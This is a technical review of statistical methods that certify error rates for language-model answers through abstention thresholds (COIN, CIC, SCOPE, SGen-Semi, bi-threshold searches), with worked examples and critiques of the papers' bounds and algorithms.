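Geifman and El-Yaniv's ImageNet result shows how the algorithm performs with plenty of data. They calibrated on about 25,000 labelled images, using the network's highest class probability as the score and δ = 0.001. With a 2% target, ResNet-50 classified 59.35% of the test images and got 1.89% of those wrong. VGG-16, an older network, classified 53.5%. ResNet-50 accepted nearly 15,000 of the calibration images, and on these the observed error rate was 1.81% and the bound was 2.00%. With that many images, the bound had to be only about 0.2 percentage points above the observed rate to hold with 99.9% confidence.

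Question-answering experiments usually have smaller calibration sets, so the choice of bound and the division of δ matter more. In *COIN*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) return an answer if its uncertainty score is at or below a threshold. They choose the largest threshold such that the bound is at most ε at that threshold and at every lower one. Each bound uses the full δ. They argue that δ need not be divided because the FDR typically does not fall as the threshold rises, and they state the usual PAC guarantee.

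As written, this condition cannot be met when the scores are all different. The strictest threshold accepts a single answer, and even if that answer is right, the threshold's bound is 95% at δ = 0.05. A working version has to start from a threshold that accepts enough answers, but the formula does not specify which one. Elsewhere, the paper describes the rule simply as choosing the largest threshold whose bound is at most ε.

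Wang and colleagues tested COIN with five language models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on TriviaQA and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning. They also tested it with five vision-language models on MMVet, a set of questions about images. They used δ = 0.05 and repeated each experiment over 100 random splits, with half of the data for calibration. On both text benchmarks, the average FDR on the test questions stayed below each target they tried.

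They measured usefulness by power, the share of the model's right answers that the rule returns. On CommonsenseQA with Qwen2.5-14B and a 15% target, COIN's power was 0.85, compared with 0.49 for conformal alignment, an earlier method that trains a separate predictor of correctness and compares every new answer with the whole calibration set. COIN reached full power at a target of 19%. However, *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* found an error rate of 16.8% for the same model on this benchmark with no threshold, and a system with that error rate can meet a 19% target by answering everything.

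Wang and colleagues record a trial's power as zero if the FDR on the test set exceeds the target, which also affects their comparisons. With Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA and a 25% target, they report a power of 0.92 for the Hoeffding version and 0.79 for the binomial version. But the Hoeffding bound is always at least as high as the binomial bound, so it cannot allow a more permissive threshold on the same calibration data. The binomial version probably scores lower because its FDR is closer to the target, so chance variation in the test set pushes it over more often. The same scoring rule may account for part of conformal alignment's deficit.

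### Strict targets and failed calibrations

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention* calls its method CIC. In its main theorem, the user fixes a grid of K thresholds before seeing the calibration data, and the FDR bound at each threshold has a failure probability of at most δ/K. CIC returns the most permissive threshold whose bound is at most ε, or reports that the target is unattainable. The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, either CIC returns no threshold or the FDR is at most ε. The theorem does not cover the algorithm used in practice, which tries the calibration scores as thresholds and uses the full δ for each.

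The experiments used seven language models and 100 random splits, again with half the data for calibration. The table gives the results on TriviaQA using the binomial bound, with semantic entropy as the score. The averages exclude splits in which CIC found no threshold.

| Model | Wrong with no threshold | Power, 5% target | Splits with no threshold, 5% target | Power, 10% target | FDR, 10% target |
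|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 0.299 | 99 | 0.567 | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 0.238 | 34 | 0.517 | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 0.390 | 4 | 0.833 | 9.1% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 11.8% | 0.670 | 0 | 0.929 | 9.2% |
| Vicuna-13B | 11.6% | 0.567 | 0 | 0.891 | 9.0% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 0.716 | 0 | 0.937 | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 0.621 | 0 | 0.999 | 8.8% |

At the 10% target, most models answer most questions, but several had error rates only slightly above 10% before declining any. The 5% target is a harder test. Qwen2.5-14B makes the fewest errors overall, yet LLaMA-3.1-8B has higher power at this target, which suggests that semantic entropy ranks LLaMA's answers better. The Hoeffding bound is too loose here, because for six of the seven models it gave no threshold in any of the 100 splits.

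The paper defines power as the share of test questions answered, but some of its CommonsenseQA results do not fit that definition well. With LLaMA-3.1-8B and a 25% target, the reported figures would then mean that about 97% of the declined answers were wrong, although random guessing among five options is wrong only 80% of the time. If power is instead the share of correct answers that are returned, as in COIN, the selection efficiencies behind the table are up to about six percentage points lower than the power figures.

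In a few results, the FDR exceeds the strictest target, 5%. For Vicuna-7B on TriviaQA, CIC found a threshold for this target in only one split, and the FDR on that split's test questions was 5.7%. For Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA, it found thresholds in 14 splits, with an average FDR of 5.5%. These results do not by themselves contradict the guarantee, under which a report of "unattainable" counts as a success. When a target is almost out of reach, the algorithm finds a threshold mainly on calibration sets that happen to understate the FDR. Among users who get a threshold, the share whose FDR is above the target can therefore be much larger than δ.

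The error rates also depend on lenient grading. The paper counts a TriviaQA answer as right if its sentence similarity to the reference is at least 0.6. In Terven and colleagues' tests, which used exact-match grading, the untrained Qwen3-14B got 42.9% of its TriviaQA answers wrong. The models and prompts differ, so grading may not explain the whole difference in error rates, but answers with a 5% FDR under one grading rule can have a much higher FDR under another.

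### A guarantee on average for model judges

Badshah and colleagues accept a weaker guarantee to keep more judgments. Their method, SCOPE, is used to decide when to trust a language model that judges which of two responses is better. Such judges can favor whichever response comes first, so SCOPE presents each pair in both orders and averages the two probabilities the judge gives to the same response. If the average is p, the uncertainty score is the entropy −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). If the judge gives a response 0.9 in both positions, the score is 0.33. If it gives 0.9 when the response comes first and 0.1 when it comes second, the average is 0.5 and the score is 0.69, the maximum. SCOPE keeps a judgment if its score is at or below the threshold.

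To set the threshold, SCOPE uses the running tally described earlier, in which each accepted right judgment subtracts ε and each accepted wrong one adds 1 − ε. SCOPE requires a tally of −1 or less, instead of zero or less, which leaves room for one new judgment to be wrong. It chooses the most permissive threshold that satisfies this condition and declines every comparison if none does. With k errors among n accepted judgments, the condition simplifies to

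(k + 1)/n ≤ ε.

The rule therefore adds one imaginary error to the count. At ε = 0.05, it needs 20 error-free judgments, compared with 59 for the binomial bound at δ = 0.05.

Badshah and colleagues state that the FDR is at most ε on average over both calibration sets and new comparisons, provided the calibration and test data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The guarantee has no δ, so a single calibration set may give an error rate above the target, as with the basic procedure of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues.

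The experiments used 2,000 comparisons from each of MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena, with human preferences as labels. The judges were Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-70B. At a 10% target, the FDR averaged between 9.7% and 9.9% over 1,000 splits. Selection efficiency ranged from 24.6% for the 7B judge on MT-Bench to 98.3% for the 32B judge on RewardBench. At a 5% target on MT-Bench, the 7B judge kept only 1.8% of its judgments and Llama-3.1-70B kept only 7.2%.

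Badshah and colleagues also report that SCOPE accepted up to 2.4 times as many judgments as a baseline. This figure matches the result for the 7B judge on MT-Bench, where the threshold tuned to the observed error rate kept only 10.2% of judgments. SCOPE's condition is stricter than requiring an observed error rate of at most ε. With the same score and judgments, it therefore could not accept more than a rule that chose the most permissive threshold meeting that requirement. The gain must come from asking the judge in both orders, since the baseline used its confidence from a single order. Asking in both orders improved the ranking and raised the judge's accuracy slightly, from 73.1% to 73.8%.

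## How are wrong answers identified when many wordings are right and labels are few?

The threshold searches described so far start from answers that someone has marked right or wrong. The easiest way to mark them is to compare each one word for word with a reference answer, but this rejects correct answers that are worded differently.

The reference answer to the Draco Malfoy question is "Thomas Andrew Felton plays Draco Malfoy in the Harry Potter movies". Alpaca-7B wrote "The actor who plays Draco Malfoy is Tom Felton". Exact match, which accepts only an answer identical to the reference, marks this wrong.

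Lee and colleagues compared human labels with exact-match labels for calibrating the threshold. They ran the threshold search for GPT-3.5-Turbo on 100 random splits of the data, with conditional probability as the score and a 25% error target. The search certified the target in all 100 splits with human labels and in none with exact-match labels. Full sentences almost never match the reference word for word, so exact match counts nearly every answer as an error and no threshold can pass. In the runs they report in detail, the exact-match system still returned about half of GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers, and those answers met the 25% target when judged by the human labels.

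### Entailment and its direction

Lee and colleagues replace exact match with entailment. The generated answer is the premise and the reference answer y is the hypothesis, so an answer is right if the reference follows from it. The FDR under this definition is the FDR-E:

FDR-E = P( G(x) does not entail y | S(x) ≠ "I don't know" ).

An answer counts as right only if the reference follows from it. "An English actor plays Draco Malfoy" counts as wrong because it follows from the reference but does not imply it. If the test instead required the answer to follow from the reference, this answer would count as right, and a model could meet any target by being vague.

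Checking whether the answer entails the reference misses a different kind of error, false details added to a correct answer. "Tom Felton plays Draco Malfoy and won an Oscar for it" entails the reference, so it counts as right even though the Oscar is invented. The FDR-E therefore covers only errors about the fact in the question.

Lee and colleagues took questions from Natural Questions, a public question-answering dataset, and turned each question and its short answer into a full reference sentence. They then labeled each generated answer by judging by hand whether it entailed that sentence. Their judgments are looser than strict logic, since even the Tom Felton answer entails its reference sentence only if the reader knows that Tom Felton is Thomas Andrew Felton.

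In a second, more doubtful example, Alpaca-7B was asked when the Benjamin Button film came out. It answered 2008 and got the film's title slightly wrong. The reference is December 25, 2008. Its answer was labeled correct, although the year does not imply the exact date. A stricter annotator would mark it wrong, which would raise the same system's FDR-E.

### Pseudo-labels from an entailment model

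Judging thousands of answers by hand is expensive, while questions with reference answers are plentiful. SGen-Semi, the semi-supervised algorithm of Lee and colleagues, uses a smaller set of answers with human labels and a larger set without them. Each unlabelled answer still needs a reference answer, but no person has to judge whether the generated answer entails the reference.

An entailment model supplies the missing verdicts. It gives each pair the score

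f_E(G(x), y) = 1 − P( G(x) contradicts y ),

and an answer gets the pseudo-label "right" if its score is at least a cut-off τ_E. As with self-consistency, a vague answer that contradicts nothing can score as high as a correct one, and then no cut-off separates the two.

The simplest approach is to treat pseudo-labels as if a person had assigned them, but this can certify an error rate lower than the true one. Suppose 12% of the accepted answers are wrong. The entailment model marks half of these as right, and it also marks some right answers, 4% of all accepted answers, as wrong. In total, it marks 10% of the accepted answers as wrong. With 10,000 pseudo-labels, the binomial upper bound at 99% confidence is 10.7%, so the algorithm would certify a target of 11% for a system with an error rate of 12%. Adding pseudo-labels would only move the bound closer to the incorrect figure of 10%.

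SGen-Semi instead uses the human labels to measure how often the entailment model is mistaken. The table shows an example with 100 accepted answers.

| | Marked right | Marked wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really right | 82 | 6 | 88 |
| Really wrong | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

A wrong answer is either marked right or marked wrong, so

P(wrong) = P(wrong, marked right) + P(wrong, marked wrong).

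The answers marked wrong also fall into two groups:

P(marked wrong) = P(wrong, marked wrong) + P(right, marked wrong).

Both equations contain P(wrong, marked wrong). Subtracting the second from the first removes it:

P(wrong) = P(wrong, marked right) − P(right, marked wrong) + P(marked wrong).

In the table, this is 0.04 − 0.06 + 0.14 = 0.12, the true error rate.

All of these probabilities refer to accepted answers. The entailment model may do worse on accepted answers than on answers in general, because it also computes the self-consistency score. An answer that it misclassifies could pass the selection rule and then be wrongly labelled "right". SGen-Semi therefore measures the entailment model's mistakes only on labelled answers that pass the threshold under test, and repeats this for each threshold.

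### Bounding the three terms

The first term, wrong answers marked right, raises the error rate, so it needs an upper bound. The algorithm sets a ceiling ε_E and looks for the lowest cut-off τ_E at which the binomial upper bound on this term is at most ε_E. Raising τ_E can only change marks from right to wrong, so this term never increases as τ_E rises. The search can therefore try many values of τ_E without dividing δ among them.

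The second term, the rate of right answers marked wrong, is subtracted, so it needs a lower bound. That bound is the smallest rate compatible with the number of such mistakes among the labelled answers.

The third term is the share of all accepted answers marked wrong. Measuring it requires no human labels, so the algorithm computes an upper bound on it from the unlabelled answers. Unlabelled data improve the estimate only through this term.

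A strict cut-off marks few wrong answers as right but many right answers as wrong. To find a good balance, Lee and colleagues try five ceilings, running from the observed error rate among the labelled answers down to a fifth of it. If that rate is 12%, the ceilings are 12%, 9.6%, 7.2%, 4.8% and 2.4%. The algorithm keeps whichever gives the lowest total, and divides δ by five to account for trying five ceilings.

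Their proof has a gap at the second term, where it applies the binomial bound as if τ_E were fixed in advance, although the algorithm chooses τ_E using the same labelled answers. The effect may be small, since the choice depends mainly on the scores of wrong answers, while the second term counts right ones. Using half of the labels to choose τ_E and the other half to count mistakes would close the gap.

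The next example shows how much the three bounds cost. Suppose 1,000 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled answers pass a threshold, with the rates in the table above, and each bound has a failure probability of 1%. The upper bound on wrong answers marked right is 5.7%, the lower bound on right answers marked wrong is 4.4%, and the upper bound on answers marked wrong is 14.8%. Together they give

5.7% − 4.4% + 14.8% = 16.1%.

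With 120 wrong answers among the 1,000 labelled ones, the ordinary binomial bound is 14.6%. Using the 10,000 extra answers gives a worse bound in this case. Even an unlimited supply of extra answers would lower the total only to 15.3%, because the uncertainty about the entailment model's mistakes would remain.

Pseudo-labels help when the entailment model is accurate, especially if human labels are scarce. If each kind of mistake affects only 1% of answers, the total with 1,000 labelled answers falls to 14.4%, compared with 14.6% from the labels alone. With 200 labelled answers, it is 16.8%, compared with 18.4%.

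### Combining the labelled and unlabelled bounds

SGen-Semi now has two bounds on the error rate. One comes directly from the human labels, and the other comes from the three-term calculation. It combines them in a weighted sum:

final bound = w_L × U_L + w_U × U_U.

Here U_L is the direct bound and U_U is the three-term bound. The weights w_L and w_U are upper bounds on the shares of accepted answers with and without human labels. In the example, these shares are 9.1% and 90.9%. With a failure probability of 0.000005 each, the weights are 10.4% and 92.1%, and the final bound is 16.4%.

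The weighted sum is unnecessarily high. Lee and colleagues assume that whether an answer has a human label is independent of whether it is right, and they point out that the labelled and unlabelled answers then have the same error rate. U_L and U_U therefore bound the same quantity, and the method already requires both bounds to hold at once. The smaller of the two is therefore a valid bound by itself, and it is never higher than the weighted sum, because the weights add up to at least 1. Using it in the example would lower the final bound from 16.4% to 14.6%.

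The independence assumption is reasonable if the user picks answers for labelling at random, but it fails if annotators label the easy answers first and skip the difficult ones. The error rate among labelled answers would then be too low, and the estimated number of mistakes by the entailment model might be too low as well.

### How many labels does this save?

Lee and colleagues calibrated SGen-Sup, the supervised method, on about 3,680 labelled answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo and 5,900 from Alpaca-7B. SGen-Semi used three quarters of these labelled answers, about 2,760 and 4,420, and 10,000 unlabelled answers for each model.

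They also varied the number of unlabelled answers, using up to 10,000 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 27,000 for Alpaca-7B. Averaged over ten random splits, selection efficiency rose as the number grew. The formula implies diminishing returns. In the example above, the bound on the share marked wrong falls from 16.7% with 1,000 unlabelled answers to 14.8% with 10,000, and it cannot fall below 14%.

The paper compares the semi-supervised method SGen-Semi with full supervision and concludes that SGen-Semi is effective with fewer labels. But the supervised efficiencies it cites, the 75% and 30% reported earlier, are averages over two systems, one using conditional probability and the other self-consistency.

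| Method | Share of human labels used | Efficiency, GPT-3.5-Turbo | Efficiency, Alpaca-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGen-Sup, conditional probability | 100% | 64.7% | 17.7% |
| SGen-Sup, self-consistency | 100% | 86.0% | 41.5% |
| Average of the two | 100% | 75.4% | 29.6% |
| SGen-Semi | 75% | 73.3% | 31.7% |

A user with all the labels could run SGen-Sup with each score, giving each run half of δ, and keep the one that answers more questions. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, halving δ would raise the bound by only about 0.2 percentage points. The fairer comparison therefore uses self-consistency alone rather than the average of two systems, which nobody would deploy. In that comparison, full supervision answers 12.6 percentage points more questions with GPT-3.5-Turbo and 9.8 points more with Alpaca-7B.

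SGen-Semi also chooses among selection rules, but most of the difference comes from the semi-supervised bound. When Lee and colleagues applied that bound to the self-consistency score alone, efficiency was 77.7% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 32.0% for Alpaca-7B, still well below the supervised 86.0% and 41.5%.

An appendix repeats the comparison for GPT-3.5-Turbo with a 15% target on QA2D, a dataset in which people had rewritten questions and answers as full sentences. SGen-Semi answered 85.0% of questions, which was more than the supervised average of 60.7% but less than the 89.6% that supervision reached with conditional probability alone.

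The paper reports no result for SGen-Sup with three quarters of the labels, so it doesn't show whether the unlabelled answers make up for the missing quarter. A rough calculation suggests that SGen-Sup would lose little from having fewer labels. For GPT-3.5-Turbo at 86% efficiency, the observed error rate has to be about 2.3 percentage points below the target to pass with all the labels, and about 2.6 points below with three quarters of them.

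SGen-Semi needs a larger margin partly because it divides δ among many more bounds. It splits its share for labelling mistakes among three kinds of selection rule, 14 search steps and five ceilings, and then halves it twice. Each bound on labelling mistakes for a single-threshold rule with GPT-3.5-Turbo therefore gets a failure probability of about 1 in 84,000, compared with 1 in 600 for each of SGen-Sup's 12 tests.

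Lee and colleagues also tested the simple approach of trusting pseudo-labels without measuring their errors. With GPT-3.5-Turbo and self-consistency, this approach answered 79.1% of questions, or 81.8% if it first discarded answers on which the entailment model had low confidence. The certified version with the same score answered 77.7%. Accounting for labelling errors thus reduced the share of questions answered by a small amount in this test, about one to four percentage points, and provided a guarantee that the simple approach lacks.

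### The reported error rates

The error rates reported with these efficiencies are probably not FDRs. For SGen-Sup on Alpaca-7B with self-consistency, the paper gives an FDR-E of 9.8% at an efficiency of 41.5%, with a target of 25%. But the search lowers the threshold until the bound reaches the target. With about 2,400 accepted calibration answers, it should stop at an observed error rate of about 22%, which is too far from 9.8% for chance to explain.

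Dividing 9.8% by 41.5% gives 23.7%, close to the expected figure. Dividing SGen-Semi's printed error rates by the share of questions each model answered gives 21.7% for GPT-3.5-Turbo (from 15.9%) and 21.6% for Alpaca-7B (from 6.9%). The printed rates therefore seem to be wrong answers as a share of all test questions, including those the system declined.

If so, SGen-Semi still met its 25% target for both models. SGen-Sup with self-consistency on GPT-3.5-Turbo would have an error rate of 25.7% instead of the printed 22.1%, slightly above the target but within chance variation for a test set of this size. Lee and colleagues list one limitation as the FDR-E often being far below the target, especially for Alpaca-7B, and suggest that a tighter bound may be needed. The division removes most of that gap.

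### Unit tests as labels for code

Entailment models are trained on ordinary sentences and can't be used to check whether a program works correctly, so Jeong and colleagues label generated code with unit tests instead. A unit test runs a program on a particular input and checks the result. They generate these tests with dynamic analysis tools, which examine a program while it runs. One such technique is fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically generated inputs.

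During calibration, the test results show which generated programs are wrong. The algorithm then sets a selection rule that controls the FDR among the programs returned, as it does for text. Jeong and colleagues also use generated tests to evaluate the finished system, a procedure they call FuzzEval. They report that the method controlled the FDR for both open and closed code models under varied experimental conditions, with "reasonable selection efficiency".

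Generating many tests helps because a few tests can miss a fault. Suppose a program gives the wrong result on 1% of inputs. Ten random tests miss the fault 90% of the time, 100 tests miss it 37% of the time, and 500 tests miss it less than 1% of the time. Fuzzers can do better than random testing by looking for inputs that make the program behave in new ways. But a fault that appears only on one rare input can go undetected after any practical number of tests.

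If the tests' expected results are correct, any program that fails is wrong, but one that passes may be wrong too. The second term in the error formula is then zero, and the true FDR is the share of returned programs that fail plus the share that pass despite a fault. If 8% of returned programs fail and the tests catch four out of five faulty programs, the true FDR is 10%. If the evaluation also uses generated tests, it will not reveal the difference between 8% and 10% when both sets of tests miss the same faults.

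### When the labels are wrong

A PAC guarantee applies to errors as the labels define them. With human labels, it limits how often a person following the same instructions would mark a returned answer as wrong. With unit tests, it limits how often returned code would fail tests generated in the same way. SGen-Semi accounts for the entailment model's disagreements with the human annotators but treats the annotators' labels as correct.

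Marking right answers as wrong makes the system too cautious, but the guarantee still holds. Exact match is an extreme case. It produced no certificates at all in the experiment with GPT-3.5-Turbo, and therefore no false ones. The guarantee is undermined when wrong answers are marked as right. If annotators wrongly accept 3% of the returned answers and never wrongly reject one, a system certified at an FDR of 25% may have a true FDR of 28%.

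More labels from the same annotators would not reveal this problem, but the three-term formula can be used to check for it. A more careful reviewer judges a random sample of the returned answers that the original annotators labelled, and the original labels serve as the pseudo-labels in the formula. If the reviewer checks 300 answers and finds none that the annotators wrongly accepted, the binomial upper bound on the rate of such mistakes is 1.5% at 99% confidence. The user can then claim an FDR of at most 26.5% by the reviewer's standard, but the failure probability rises by 0.01.

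Such a check still depends on the reviewer's standard. A reviewer who requires the exact release date would reject the Benjamin Button answer, but one who requires only the year would accept it.

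## How does the two-score rule work, and how are its thresholds found?

The bi-threshold rule returns an answer only if each of two scores reaches its own cut-off:

s(x) = 1 if f₁(x, G(x)) ≥ τ₁ and f₂(x, G(x)) ≥ τ₂, and s(x) = 0 otherwise.

Lee and colleagues use the answer's conditional probability as f₁ and its self-consistency score as f₂.

Each answer can be plotted as a point on a plane, with f₁ on the horizontal axis and f₂ on the vertical axis. A threshold on f₁ alone is a vertical line, and the system returns every answer to the right of it. A threshold on f₂ alone is a horizontal line, and the system returns every answer above it. With both thresholds, the system returns only the answers in the upper right corner.

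The next table adds a second score to the ten-answer example and applies the cut-offs τ₁ = 0.40 and τ₂ = 0.7.

| First score | Second score | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | right | returned |
| 0.90 | 0.8 | right | returned |
| 0.85 | 0.7 | right | returned |
| 0.80 | 0.2 | wrong | declined, second score too low |
| 0.70 | 0.9 | right | returned |
| 0.60 | 0.8 | right | returned |
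| 0.50 | 0.3 | wrong | declined, second score too low |
| 0.40 | 0.9 | right | returned |
| 0.30 | 0.9 | wrong | declined, first score too low |
| 0.20 | 0.1 | wrong | declined, both scores too low |

The rule returns all six right answers and no wrong ones. The first score alone can return only three answers without an error. The second score alone can't return any, because one of the four answers that share its highest value, 0.9, is wrong.

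For a given τ₁, a second cut-off can only remove answers, but it helps because it allows a lower τ₁. With τ₁ = 0.40 and no second cut-off, the system would return eight answers, two of them wrong. The second cut-off removes those two, which scored 0.80 and 0.50, so τ₁ no longer has to be as high as 0.85 to exclude them.

A second threshold helps more when the two scores miss different errors. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and each score's threshold lets through 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Either threshold alone gives an FDR of 18%. If the two tests are independent among right answers and among wrong answers, 81% of the right answers and 9% of the wrong ones pass both, and the FDR falls to 7%. But if the same wrong answers pass both tests, while still only 81% of the right answers do, the FDR rises from 18% to 20% because the second threshold removes only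 right answers.

One of the scores may also be better overall. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) cites a comparison by Cole and colleagues where consistency between samples generally did better than likelihood on question answering, particularly for ambiguous questions. A weaker score is still worth adding if it catches errors that the stronger one misses. For instance, likelihood can catch a mistake that a model repeats in every sample if the model gives each wording of it a low probability.

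### Neuro-selection functions

Lee and colleagues treat both rules as members of a larger class, which they call neuro-selection functions:

s(x) = 1 if every entry of WΦ(x) + b is at least 0, and s(x) = 0 otherwise.

Φ(x) is a list of features, which are numbers describing the question and the model's answer. Each row of the weight matrix W produces one weighted sum of the features, and the vector b adds a constant to each sum. The system returns the answer only if none of the results is negative.

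For the single-threshold rule, Φ(x) contains one score, W is 1 and b is −τ, so the condition is f − τ ≥ 0. For the bi-threshold rule, Φ(x) = (f₁, f₂), W is the identity matrix and b = (−τ₁, −τ₂), so the two conditions are f₁ − τ₁ ≥ 0 and f₂ − τ₂ ≥ 0. With the cut-offs used above, the wrong answer with scores 0.80 and 0.2 has differences of 0.40 and −0.5. The system declines it because the second difference is negative.

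The class contains many other rules. If W has the single row (1, 1), the system adds the scores and compares the total with one cut-off. Each further row adds another straight line across the plane, and an answer must be on the accepted side of every line. A rule that accepts an answer when either score is high has this form only if Φ includes another feature, such as the larger of the two scores.

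The published algorithms learn only the cut-offs in b. The user fixes W and the features Φ in advance, and Lee and colleagues leave learning them to future work. In SGen-Semi, W has three possible settings, which use the first score, the second score or both.

### A binary search inside a binary search

Algorithm 6 in Lee and colleagues' paper finds the two thresholds with two nested searches, because there is no longer a single sorted list to search. Let N be the number of calibration answers, including those without human labels, and let I = ⌈log₂ N⌉.

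1. Sort the answers by f₁, and separately by f₂.
2. Set τ₁ to the middle value of the first list.
3. Keep τ₁ fixed and run a binary search for τ₂ over the second list. At each step, compute the FDR bound for the answers that pass both cut-offs. Lower τ₂ if the bound is at most ε, and raise it otherwise.
4. After I steps, check whether any of these bounds was at most ε. If so, lower τ₁. If not, raise it.
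5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until I values of τ₁ have had their turn.

The algorithm tests I² pairs of cut-offs and gives each a failure probability of δ/I². In the experiments with 10,000 unlabelled answers, I is 14, so there are 196 pairs. Testing them all takes little computing because the system scores each answer only once, but dividing δ among more pairs makes each bound looser. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, each bound on the entailment model's mistakes gets a failure probability of about 1 in 1.2 million, compared with 1 in 84,000 for a single-threshold rule.

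The ten-answer example shows how the search proceeds. Ten answers are too few for a bound to certify anything useful, so the search here compares the observed error rate with a 10% target.

| Outer step | τ₁ | Values of τ₂, in order | Most answers returned by a passing pair | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.8 pass, 0.7 pass, 0.3 pass, 0.2 fail | 4 | lower τ₁ |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.8 pass, 0.7 pass, 0.3 fail, 0.7 pass | 5 | lower τ₁ |
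| 3 | 0.40 | 0.8 pass, 0.7 pass, 0.3 fail, 0.7 pass | 6 | lower τ₁ |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.8 fail, 0.9 fail, 0.9 fail, 0.9 fail | none | stop |

At the third outer step, the search finds the threshold pair that returns six answers, all correct. It then tries a lower τ₁, which admits the wrong answer with a second score of 0.9. Any value of τ₂ that excludes this answer also excludes all the others.

The algorithm should now return the pair it found at the third step, but the pseudocode returns the last pair tested whenever any pair has passed. Here that is τ₁ = 0.30 and τ₂ = 0.9, which gives four answers, one of them wrong. The single-threshold search has a similar fault, but its last threshold is usually next to one that passed. In the nested search, the last pair can be far from any that passed, because a failed inner search ends at the top of the second list. With thousands of calibration answers,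 a rule with τ₂ at the top of that list would decline nearly every question.

The guarantee still holds, because the algorithm also returns the bound for that pair, which would be close to 100%, but the rule becomes useless. Recording every pair that passes and returning the one that accepts the most calibration answers would fix this. As in the single-threshold search, this needs no further tests. SGen-Semi answered 73.3% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's questions, so the fault evidently did not affect that result, and the released code may differ from the pseudocode.

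The search has another weakness, even if the last pair passes. It lowers τ₁ whenever some value of τ₂ works, however few answers that pair returns, so it may miss the pair with the highest selection efficiency. If the second score can meet the target alone, τ₁ tends to fall to the lowest value in its list, where it removes almost nothing. This happens in the example when the target is 20%. The search ends at τ₁ = 0.30 and τ₂ = 0.7, and returns the same seven answers as a cut-off of 0.7 on the second score alone.

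Swapping the two scores can therefore change the result. With a target of 20%, no pair of cut-offs in this example returns more than seven answers, so the bias does no harm here, but it could in a larger set. Suppose a moderate τ₁ with a lenient τ₂ would return half of the answers, while the lowest τ₁ meets the target only with a very strict τ₂. The search would choose the second pair, even if it returned only a fifth of the answers.

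### Choosing among three rules

Because a user doesn't know in advance whether the second score will help, Algorithm 7 fits three rules: a threshold on f₁, a threshold on f₂, and the bi-threshold rule. Each gets a third of δ. If several rules meet the target, the algorithm returns the one with the highest bound. If none does, it returns the one with the lowest.

The search chooses the highest bound because the bound serves as a stand-in for selection efficiency. A rule whose bound is well below ε has probably declined more answers than it needed to, while a bound just under ε suggests that the rule makes about as many errors as the user allows.

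The stand-in can be wrong, because a bound may also be high when few answers pass. Suppose there are 1,000 human-labelled calibration answers, with ε and δ both 0.05. The threshold on f₁ accepts 125 answers, all correct, and has a bound of 4.99%. The threshold on f₂ accepts 600 answers, 14 of them wrong, and has a bound of about 4.8%. Algorithm 7 would keep the threshold on f₁ because its bound is higher, and would answer about a fifth as many questions as it would with the threshold on f₂.

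The share of calibration answers that pass a rule directly estimates its selection efficiency and can be measured without labels, so no stand-in is needed. Choosing the successful rule with the largest share would also preserve the guarantee, because the three rules' bounds all hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

Choosing the rule with the highest bound also makes the fault in the nested search more serious. The pseudocode marks a rule as successful if any pair of thresholds passed, even when the returned pair has a bound above ε. The method would then choose a bi-threshold rule with a bound of nearly 100% over two single-threshold rules that met the target.

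### The cost of more tests

If none of the n accepted answers is wrong, a test with failure probability δ′ certifies the target when

n ≥ ln δ′ / ln(1 − ε).

The table shows the formula's results for 1,000 human-labeled calibration answers, with ε and δ again set to 0.05. Each binary search takes ten steps.

| Procedure | Failure probability per test | Error-free answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Single-threshold search | δ/10 | 104 |
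| Single-threshold search within Algorithm 7 | δ/30 | 125 |
| Bi-threshold search | δ/100 | 149 |
| Bi-threshold search within Algorithm 7 | δ/300 | 170 |
| Testing every pair of 1,000 values per score | δ/1,000,000 | 328 |

Using one score requires 104 answers. Using two requires 149, and comparing the three rules raises that to 170. A user who makes the three-way comparison and ends up with a single-threshold rule needs 125 answers instead of 104.

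A fixed grid is a simple alternative to the nested search. The user chooses ten cut-offs for each score before seeing the calibration data and tests all 100 pairs. This also needs 149 error-free answers, but the user can then pick the passing pair that returns the most answers, without assuming anything about how the FDR changes with τ₁ or τ₂. However, the best pair may lie between the grid lines. A separate set of unlabelled answers can help the user place the cut-offs, for instance at the deciles of each score.

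The extra tests matter most when labels are scarce and the target is strict. With 1,000 accepted answers, 200 of them wrong, switching from a single-threshold to the bi-threshold search within Algorithm 7 raises the bound by only about 1.4 percentage points. A second score that removes even a modest number of errors would offset that increase.

### When a corner is the wrong shape

A corner rejects an answer that falls just short on one score, however high the other score is. With the cut-offs from the ten-answer example, an answer scoring 0.40 and 0.7 is accepted, but one scoring 0.39 and 1.0 is rejected. This makes sense only if a high second score can't make up for a slightly low first score.

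The best rule accepts the answers least likely to be wrong. *Soft Dice Confidence* (2024), a paper on image segmentation, restates the result that, without ties, this rule needs only one threshold on a score that ranks inputs by expected loss. When that ranking uses two scores, the accepted region need not be a corner of the plane they form.

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, express the same ranking as a likelihood ratio, using the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on choosing between two hypotheses. The ratio for a pair of scores is how common that pair is among right answers divided by how common it is among wrong ones. If the two scores are independent within each group, the pair's ratio is the product of the two scores' individual ratios, so a high ratio for one score can offset a low ratio for the other. For example, if the first score is three times as common among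 right answers as among wrong ones, and the second is half as common, the combined ratio is 1.5.

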